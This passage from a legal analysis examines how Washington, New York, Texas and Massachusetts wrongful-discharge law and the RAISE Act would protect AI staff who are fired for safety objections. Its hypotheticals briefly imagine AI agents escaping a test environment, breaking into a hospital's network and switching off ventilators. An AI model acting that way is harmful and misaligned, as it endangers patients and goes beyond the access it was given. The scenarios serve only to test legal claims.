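Washington state's version of the claim covers many people who work on AI, because Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters there. The state's highest court first recognised the claim in 1984, in the case of a financial controller who said a paper company had fired him for introducing accounting that a federal anti-corruption law required. Like California, Washington accepts policies found in constitutions, statutes and regulations, but it also accepts those found in earlier judicial decisions.

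Of the Washington decisions, Kevin Gardner's is the most favourable to the employee. Gardner drove an armoured truck for Loomis. On March 10, 1994, he was waiting outside a Spokane bank while his partner was inside. The bank's manager ran out screaming for help, with a man carrying a knife about 15 feet behind her. Gardner looked around the car park, saw nobody who could help, and got out, locking the truck behind him. By then the man had seized another woman and was holding the knife to her throat. Gardner followed them into the bank, where his partner distracted the man, and Gardner and a customer tackled him. The woman was unharmed.

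Loomis had an absolute rule that drivers must never leave the truck unattended, and it fired Gardner for breaking it. A federal judge asked the state's highest court whether this violated Washington's public policy. In the Washington Supreme Court's *Gardner v. Loomis Armored, Inc* (1996), the majority said it did. It adopted a test from Henry Perritt, a scholar of employment law, which has four parts:

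1. *Clarity.* A clear public policy exists.
2. *Jeopardy.* Discouraging what the employee did would put that policy at risk.
3. *Causation.* The employee's conduct caused the firing.
4. *Absence of justification.* The employer has no overriding reason for the firing.

Gardner's lawyers first proposed a public policy of helping the police. The court did not find this policy clear enough, because the statutes they cited mostly concern people whom an officer has asked for help. They also proposed a policy of being a good Samaritan. The court was willing to assume this policy existed but thought it too weak to override an employer's rules, because otherwise a delivery driver could stop for every motorist with car trouble.

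The court accepted a narrower policy of saving people from imminent death or serious injury. It inferred this policy from many laws that make exceptions when a life is in danger, such as those that excuse force used to protect someone and crimes committed under threat of death, rather than from any single statute. In dissent, Justice Madsen objected that the majority had built the policy from laws only loosely related to it. A California court would probably share that concern because of the tethering requirement.

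The other three parts also depended on the emergency. Firing Gardner would discourage future rescuers, and he reasonably believed that he was the woman's only source of help. Loomis said it had fired him for leaving the truck and not for the rescue, but the court refused to separate the two. Loomis had serious reasons for the rule, since robbers might stage an emergency to lure a driver out, and in 1991 a man had shot and killed a driver who left the truck to help a partner. The court left the rule in force but held that Loomis could not fire Gardner for breaking it in those circumstances.

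### When another law already offers a remedy

For about a decade, Washington's courts rejected some employees' claims because another law already protected the public policy they relied on. In 2005, for example, employees who had reported safety violations and fraud at the Hanford nuclear site lost because federal law gave nuclear whistleblowers an adequate remedy. Under this rule, employees could lose even if they were unable to use the other remedy.

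That nearly happened to Charles Rose, who had driven trucks for more than 30 years. He hauled hay in loads of 50 tons or more from Ellensburg to ports in western Washington, under a federal rule that limited him to 60 hours of driving a week. In November 2009, he says, his supervisor told him to take a load to Seattle that would put him over the limit, and to falsify his records to hide it. Rose was afraid of falling asleep at the wheel. He refused, and Anderson Hay & Grain fired him.

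Rose sued under a federal law that protects truck drivers, but he should have gone to the Secretary of Labor first. By the time the federal court dismissed his case, the 180-day deadline for doing so had passed. The state courts then rejected his tort claim because the federal remedy, which he could no longer use, was adequate.

The Washington Supreme Court's *Rose v. Anderson Hay and Grain Company* (2015) revived the plaintiff's claim and overruled earlier cases on when another remedy bars the tort. Another remedy now bars it only if the legislature meant that remedy to be exclusive, expressly or by implication. The majority saw no legitimate interest in protecting an employer's power to break the law, and it thought employees would hesitate to obey the law if they had to guess whether a judge would find another statute's remedy adequate. Justice Fairhurst argued in dissent that the tort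 exists to protect the public, not the employee, so it is unnecessary wherever a statute already protects the public.

Under this decision, if Congress creates a special complaints procedure for AI staff, an engineer in Washington who misses its deadline can still bring the tort claim, unless Congress makes the procedure exclusive or expressly overrides state law.

### The unpadded gym

David Martin, an assistant director of the fitness centre at Gonzaga University in Spokane, complained about the bare concrete walls of its basketball courts and lost his wrongful discharge claim. Several students had already been injured running into the walls. The university had considered padding since 2004, and Martin's own supervisor had recommended it in 2007.

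In February 2012 Martin emailed a senior official a proposal for a swimming programme, which he says would have helped pay for padding. He insisted on discussing it with that official alone, argued with his supervisors at a meeting the next day, and walked out mid-shift. The university put him on leave. He then wrote to its president, although the terms of his leave forbade it. On March 7 a student hit one of the walls and suffered a concussion. The university fired Martin the next day for insubordination and poor performance, and installed padding later that year.

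The Washington Supreme Court's *Martin v. Gonzaga University* (2018) first corrected the lower court, which had used Perritt's four-part test. That test is only for unusual cases like Gardner's. Most claims fall into the same four groups as in California, which include refusals to break the law and reports of misconduct. For those, Washington uses a simpler analysis:

1. The employee identifies a clear public policy that the firing may have violated.
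2. The employee offers evidence that the protected conduct was a cause of the firing.
3. The employer offers evidence of a legitimate reason.
4. The employee shows that this reason is a pretext, or that the protected conduct was still a substantial factor.

Martin's claim failed at the first step because he admitted that no policy or regulation required padding, and the court found no statute or judicial decision that did. His "mere opinion" that the walls needed it was not enough, even if he sincerely believed that students were in danger, because the court looked at how wrongful the employer's conduct was. Neither the injuries nor the university's later decision to install the pads changed the result.

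He would also have lost on causation. His emails did not mention the danger to students, the court had no copy of the proposal, and other employees had asked for padding without losing their jobs.

*Martin* also shows that Washington's broader list of policy sources may be of little help to someone who fears a new technology. The court looked for a decision about padding the walls of a gym. It did not discuss negligence law, so an AI researcher could still try to use that as a policy source, since judges made most of it. But a researcher who cites only a general duty of care should expect a court to look for a more specific decision.

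### What the successful objections had in common

The table compares the employees by three features that seem to have helped them. Martin is included for contrast.

| Employee | A specific rule | A false statement | People in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheets | Ban on misleading food labels | Yes, to customers | None in particular |
| Wheeler | Federal nuclear safety regulations | No | Wheeler himself |
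| Lorenz | Ban on false statements to federal agencies | Yes, to NASA | Future shuttle crews |
| Jasper | Staffing ratios | No | The children at the centre |
| Rose | 60-hour driving limit | Yes, in his driving records | Rose and other road users |
| Gardner | None | No | A hostage with a knife at her throat |
| Martin (lost) | None | No | Students who used the courts |

A specific rule was the most useful of the three. Five of the six successful employees could point to one, and Sheets didn't need to show an emergency because the labelling law was so clear. Courts could also avoid technical questions when there was a rule. They didn't have to decide how tired a driver can safely be, for example, because federal regulators had already set a 60-hour limit.

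A company's false statements helped fired employees' claims for the same reason that deception law helps AI staff in California. A company may not lie to NASA about the strength of the metal in a spacecraft's fuel tank, even if no rule sets a minimum strength.

Gardner's is the only one of these cases in which a court accepted danger to identifiable people in place of a specific rule, and the victim there might have died within minutes. The students at Gonzaga were also identifiable, but no law required padding and nobody needed rescuing when Martin sent his proposal. The number of people at risk played little part in any of these decisions. A researcher who says that a model could kill millions describes a far larger harm than the one Gardner prevented, but that harm is less certain and less immediate.

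### Two evaluators in Washington

Suppose an evaluator at an AI company near Seattle finds that a new model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Shortly before the company sends its results to a federal agency, a manager tells the evaluator to write that the model could not do this. The evaluator refuses, and the company fires them.

The evaluator has a strong claim. The evaluator refused to break the law, so a judge would use the simpler analysis from *Martin* instead of Perritt's test. The policy comes from section 1001, as it did for Lorenz, and Rose's case shows that Washington accepts federal rules as a source. It should not matter whether any law required the company to run the test, because the crime is lying to the agency about it. If the company blamed poor performance, the evaluator would need evidence such as the manager's message and good reviews from before the refusal.

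The company would probably say that the manager wanted a different interpretation, not a lie, and AI test results can often be interpreted in more than one way. A model might fail when asked once but succeed in one of ten attempts. A manager who wants to report the single attempt, and describe it accurately, may only disagree about method, but one who knows about the success and still wants to tell the agency that the model "cannot" do the task is asking for a false statement. The evaluator should explain this in writing when refusing, because Colorado requires the employer to have known the reason for the refusal, and in Washington the explanation would help prove why the company fired the evaluator.

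Section 1001 covers false statements to the federal government, so an evaluator told to mislead a state office, a foreign government's testing institute or a nonprofit would need to base the claim on another law.

A second evaluator tells the same manager that the next training run could produce a model nobody can control, and that the company should cancel it. The company also fires this evaluator. If no law restricts the run, the claim should fail at the first step, as Martin's did. The evaluator may have much more relevant expertise than Martin had, but the court asked what the law required of the employer.

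The evaluator's lawyer might argue that the case fits none of the four groups and that the policy in *Gardner* protects anyone who tries to save lives. Under Perritt's test, causation would be easy to prove if the company admitted that it fired the evaluator for opposing the run. Clarity would be the main obstacle, because the policy covers people in imminent danger, and a model that does not exist yet puts nobody in such danger. Jeopardy would also be difficult to prove, because the evaluator has time to approach executives, the board or the government, whereas Gardner had seconds to act and saw no other help. The company would also argue that it must be free to decide which models to train.

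*Gardner* would be much more useful in a real emergency. Suppose an evaluator is monitoring a test alone at night and sees that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's network and is switching off ventilators. Nobody with authority answers the phone, and the evaluator reasonably believes that nobody else can act in time to save the patients. The evaluator stops the test without the approval that a company rule requires, and the company fires them for breaking the rule. Loomis's rule existed to keep its own staff alive, and the court still made an exception to it, so a rule that protects an expensive experiment should be easier to overcome.

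## Which states offer fired AI staff little or no common-law claim?

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, has rejected the tort of wrongful discharge for more than 40 years, even for employees who refused to break the law. Paul Lorenz, the engineer who refused to mislead NASA, would have had no claim there. Alabama, Florida and Georgia also reject the tort. Texas and Massachusetts recognise it, but so narrowly that most claims based on AI safety objections would fail. An AI developer with offices in several states may therefore owe different duties to researchers who give the same warning.

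### New York waits for its legislature

New York's Court of Appeals rejected a wrongful discharge claim in *Murphy v. American Home Products Corp.* (1983). Murphy, who worked in the company's finance department, said it held back his career and finally fired him because he had told top managers about accounting improprieties. Cardozo School of Law's *Case Sequence* (2019) reprints the case.

The court accepted that other states had begun to protect such employees. But it thought the legislature should decide whether New York would follow, because legislators could hear from everyone affected, set different standards for different kinds of job and apply the change only to future firings. Justice Clark had made much the same argument in his dissent in Tameny's case.

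The court also rejected Murphy's claims for emotional distress and for breach of an implied promise to treat him fairly. On the implied promise, it reasoned that an employer with an unlimited right to end a job cannot have silently promised to limit that right. Judge Meyer agreed with the court about the wrongful discharge tort but would have allowed the fair-treatment claim. He doubted that allowing it would drive industry out of New York, since states such as California and New Jersey had gone further without losing theirs. The later growth of AI companies in California supports his view.

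The court has since applied *Murphy* to employees with sympathetic cases. In 1987 it ruled against a man who said the drug company Sterling had fired him for refusing to take part in tax avoidance schemes and slush funds. In 2003 it ruled against a doctor who said the New York Times had fired her for refusing to violate patients' confidentiality. An engineer in Manhattan who is fired for refusing an order to hack a rival therefore has no common-law tort claim.

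### The lawyer and the compliance officer

The Court of Appeals has made one exception, for a lawyer named Wieder. He joined a New York law firm in 1986 and asked it to handle his purchase of a flat, but the colleague who took on the work neglected it and lied to him about it. Two senior partners admitted they knew the colleague was "a pathological liar". The profession's rules required lawyers to report such dishonesty, and Wieder pressed the firm until it did. It fired him in March 1988, a few days after he filed papers in its most important case.

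In *Wieder v. Skala* (1992), the court let Wieder sue for breach of contract. It reasoned that a law firm and the lawyers it hires implicitly agree to follow their profession's rules, and that Wieder could have lost his licence by keeping quiet. The court called his arguments for a tort claim persuasive but rejected the claim. Even this exception gives an employee less than a Tameny claim would, because contract damages are narrower than tort damages.

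Joseph Sullivan, chief compliance officer of the hedge fund business Peconic, tried to extend the exception to people whose job is to keep a company within the law. According to his complaint, he confronted the chief executive, William Harnisch, about selling shares ahead of the firm's clients, and Harnisch fired him days later. Sullivan pointed out that federal rules require investment advisers to have a compliance officer. The New York Court of Appeals ruled against him by five votes to two in *Sullivan v Harnisch* (2012).

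The majority treated Sullivan differently from Wieder partly because he had four other titles and, by his account, a 15 percent stake in the business, so compliance was only part of his job. He also did not work with other compliance officers who policed themselves under shared professional rules. The majority added that federal regulation gave it no reason to expand state employment law, since Congress could protect such employees. By then Congress had passed a law protecting people who report securities violations to the government, but Sullivan had complained only to Harnisch.

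Many AI safety staff are in Sullivan's position. A head of safety who also manages a research group has mixed duties, as he did. A full-time evaluator does not have that problem, but belongs to no self-governing profession whose rules also bind the developer. The court left open whether any employee outside a law firm could qualify, and an AI evaluator would have difficulty becoming the first.

Chief Judge Lippman warned in dissent that compliance officers would now learn to "keep their heads down". The law firm memo *New York's Employment At-Will Doctrine Puts Private Company Compliance Personnel At Risk* (Cleary Gottlieb, 2012) called New York an outlier and expressed concern that the decision would undermine internal compliance. Lippman's criticism is persuasive because a company creates a compliance or safety post so that someone will notice trouble early and raise it internally, and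 under *Sullivan* that person can be fired for doing so.

A written promise may give a New York employee another way to sue. In 1982 the Court of Appeals let Walton Weiner take the publisher McGraw-Hill to trial for breach of contract. The company had recruited him from a rival with an assurance of job security, and its handbook promised to dismiss people only for "just and sufficient cause". Sullivan claimed that Peconic had a policy against retaliation but could not point to any statement of it. AI safety staff would have better evidence than he did if their company had promised in writing not to punish them for raising safety concerns. But many handbooks state that they are not contracts, and in 2001 the same court held that such a disclaimer defeated the claim of an employee who relied on his company's promise against reprisals.

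### Texas protects only a refusal to commit a crime

Sabine Pilot Service told Michael Hauck, a deckhand, to pump the boat's bilges every day. A placard on board warned that pumping them into the water was illegal, and a Coast Guard officer confirmed this when Hauck called. Hauck said the company fired him for refusing to pump the bilges, but the company said it fired him for refusing to swab the deck and man the radio.

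In *Sabine Pilot Service, Inc. v. Hauck* (1985), the Texas Supreme Court created a very narrow exception to at-will employment. It applies only if the employee refused to break a law that carries criminal penalties and can prove that the refusal was the *only* reason for the firing. The court said judges could amend the at-will rule because judges had created it, rejecting Sabine's argument that only the legislature should make exceptions.

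The second condition is far stricter than California's, which requires the refusal to be a substantial reason for the firing. If a jury had believed that Hauck was fired partly over the deck and the radio, he would have lost the case. An AI engineer in Texas who refuses to run an illegal test has the same difficulty if the company can show that an unrelated missed deadline also contributed to the firing.

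The exception does not cover people who report crimes. Lynda Austin, an emergency room nurse, noticed in 1992 that another nurse seemed to be under the influence of drugs. She then learned that he was giving patients prescription medicine without a doctor's authorisation. She reported him to her supervisor, who told her to keep it to herself and fired her that December. Austin later found out that the supervisor was a friend of the other nurse's family.

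In *Austin v. HealthTrust, Inc.* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court refused Austin's request for a new claim limited to reports of conduct with a "probable adverse effect upon the public". That wording might have covered an AI researcher who reported a danger that broke no law. The legislature had considered a bill with almost the same wording in 1995, but a committee removed it, and even the weaker bill failed. Legislators had instead protected particular groups, such as hospital staff and people who work with hazardous chemicals, with different deadlines and remedies for each. The court thought a general claim would make those limits pointless.

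Texas law differs sharply from California's here. In an earlier ruling discussed in *Austin*, a Texas appeal court held in 1994 that an employee of a cancer treatment centre had no claim after he reported an alleged plot to replace new parts in radiation machines with defective used ones. California's courts let Richard Green sue after he made a very similar complaint about defective aircraft parts.

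Justice Gonzalez agreed that Austin should lose, partly because a statute would have protected her if she had reported the nurse to the state's nursing board. But he wrote that the Texas Supreme Court could still create a narrow exception in a more compelling case. The court has been reluctant to do so. In *Ed Rachal Foundation v. D'Unger* (2006), it overturned a ruling for a ranch employee who said he lost his job for trying to find out what had happened to three Mexican nationals. A lower court had thought his employer was drawing him into a cover-up. The supreme court held that the existing exception protects employees told to commit a crime but doesn't cover those told not to report one.

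Texas also has no whistleblower statute that covers private employees in general, according to *Chapter 9-22 Whistleblower*, part of a guide to Texas claims.

### Massachusetts and internal disagreements

Massachusetts gives employees more protection than Texas does, but its courts try to exclude disputes over how an employer is managed. In *Smith-Pfeffer v. Superintendent of the Walter E. Fernald State School* (1989), the state's highest court described three kinds of protected conduct: asserting a legal right, doing what the law requires, and refusing to do what it forbids. Smith-Pfeffer had opposed the superintendent's plan to reorganise a state school for people with intellectual disabilities. The court ruled against her, reasoning that if every employee who did something socially useful had a claim, employers would need good cause for any firing.

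Three years later the court applied this reasoning to patient care. Anita Wright, an assistant director of nursing, told a team from the Shriners' national headquarters about problems between doctors and nurses at the charity's hospital in Springfield. The hospital fired her, and a jury found in her favour. In *Wright v. Shriners Hospital for Crippled Children* (1992), the court overturned the verdict because her reports concerned internal matters and no law had required her to make them. It also declined to treat the regulations governing her profession as a source of public policy.

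In 1997 the court held that Massachusetts protects employees who report suspected crimes internally. An engineer in Boston would therefore have a plausible claim if she were fired for telling a manager that an AI agent is inside a hospital's computers and that the company is letting it continue. A safety director fired for complaining that the evaluation team is too small to protect the public would probably lose, because that complaint is much closer to the one in Wright.

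### A new safety law without a tort to use it

New York passed its own frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025 and then rewrote it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that borrowed much of the California text. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

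The duties in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* closely resemble those in SB 53. Both laws require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and fines repeat offenders up to $3 million. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit dedicated to enforcing the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

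The final RAISE Act does not protect employees. An earlier version had a section protecting employees, contractors and corporate officers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It would have required employers to post notices of the staff's rights and allowed employees to ask a court for a temporary order, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. Cooley lists the section's removal among the 2026 changes, but MultiState places it in an earlier amendment. The final Act also rules out private lawsuits over violations. Members of the public, presumably including employees, can report an incident to the state's new AI office, but nothing in the Act stops a company from firing an employee who does.

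Like SB 53, the Act preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law", but New York has no equivalent of the Tameny claim.

Suppose that in April 2027 a developer with offices in San Francisco and Manhattan skips a test that its published framework requires. An engineer in each office objects to a manager, and the company fires both. The San Francisco engineer can cite SB 53 as the source of public policy for a Tameny claim. New York imposes a duty in almost identical words, but the Manhattan engineer has no equivalent tort claim and would have to rely on section 740 of New York's Labor Law. According to JD Supra's *Employers Beware*, a reasonable belief in a violation is now enough under that section.

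Illinois is the third state with a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Its courts recognise the tort, so a specific duty in that law could help a fired employee, although Mark Turner's case shows that a general appeal to safety would not. In Texas, a breach of the framework would not support a claim even if the state copied SB 53 word for word, because the breach would carry only a civil penalty and *Sabine Pilot* requires a criminal one. Federal statutes on hacking and false statements would help Texas employees more, because *Sabine Pilot* covers federal crimes as well as state ones.

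### Which state's law applies?

An employee who works in one state for a company based in another may be able to choose where to sue, but the court must still decide which state's law to apply. Texas courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, considering where the harm and the wrongful conduct happened, where each side is based, and where the working relationship was centred. California courts apply the law of the state whose policy would suffer more if ignored. For remote workers, both approaches often lead to the law of the state where they do the job. A researcher who works from home in Brooklyn for a San Francisco company should therefore expect New York law to apply.

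California courts also presume that the state's statutes do not apply to events outside California. In 1996 the California Court of Appeal refused to apply the state's discrimination law to a woman from Washington state who worked mostly outside California on an Arco subsidiary's ships, even though the subsidiary had its headquarters in California. An employee has a better argument for applying California law if managers made the unlawful decision there.

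Employment contracts often name the law that will govern them. Section 925 of California's Labor Code bars employers from requiring people who primarily live and work in California, as a condition of the job, to bring a California dispute elsewhere or give up the protection of California law. The employee can cancel such a clause, and the court can order the employer to pay the employee's legal fees for doing so. The section covers arbitration as well as lawsuits, and applies to contracts signed, changed or extended since the start of 2017. So a Texas company cannot use a standard clause choosing Texas law to avoid a Tameny claim by a researcher in its Palo Alto office.

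Section 925 does not apply if the employee's own lawyer helped negotiate the clause about where to sue or which law to use, an exception that could affect senior AI staff. A well-known researcher may hire a lawyer to negotiate a large share package, and that lawyer should be careful not to give up California law in the same agreement.

### An evaluator in Austin

Suppose an evaluator lives in Austin, Texas, and works in the small local office of a developer based in San Francisco. One Tuesday the evaluator sees that AI agents have left their test environment and are using a hospital's computers. The evaluator tells a manager in San Francisco, who lets the test continue and fires the evaluator by video call that Friday.

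Whether the evaluator has a claim depends on which state's law applies. The claim would be very strong under California law, because the manager knew of the break-in and let it continue. Because the evaluator reported a crime rather than refusing to commit one, there is no claim under Texas law.

The evaluator would do better to sue in San Francisco, where the courts can hear the case because the company is headquartered there. The evaluator's lawyer would stress that the manager was in California when making the decision and allowing the intrusion to continue. The company would answer that the evaluator lived, worked and lost pay in Texas, and that Texas has chosen to let employers fire workers in such cases. The company probably has the better argument, though the manager's role makes the outcome uncertain. A Texas court would be even more likely to apply Texas law.

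A clause choosing California law would help, but how much depends on its wording and on the court. In *Nedlloyd Lines B.V. v. Superior Court* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that a clause governing an agreement also covered related tort claims. In 1999, the Texas Supreme Court held that a clause about how to interpret and enforce a contract did not cover torts. Even in California, the company could argue that the clause doesn't cover the evaluator's claim, because *Tameny* held that the employer's duty comes from public policy and not from the contract. The evaluator would be safer with a clause that covers every dispute arising from the employment, including its end.

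If the contract chose Texas law instead, section 925 would not help the evaluator, who does not primarily live and work in California. A researcher who agrees to move from the San Francisco office to Austin loses that protection, perhaps without noticing. Before signing the transfer, the researcher should ask for a broad clause choosing California law.

The evaluator would have a claim even in Texas if fired for refusing an order from the manager to restart the agents inside the hospital's network. Restarting them would be a federal crime, so *Sabine Pilot* would apply. But the refusal would have to be the only reason for the firing, and a single poor performance review could persuade a jury that it was not.
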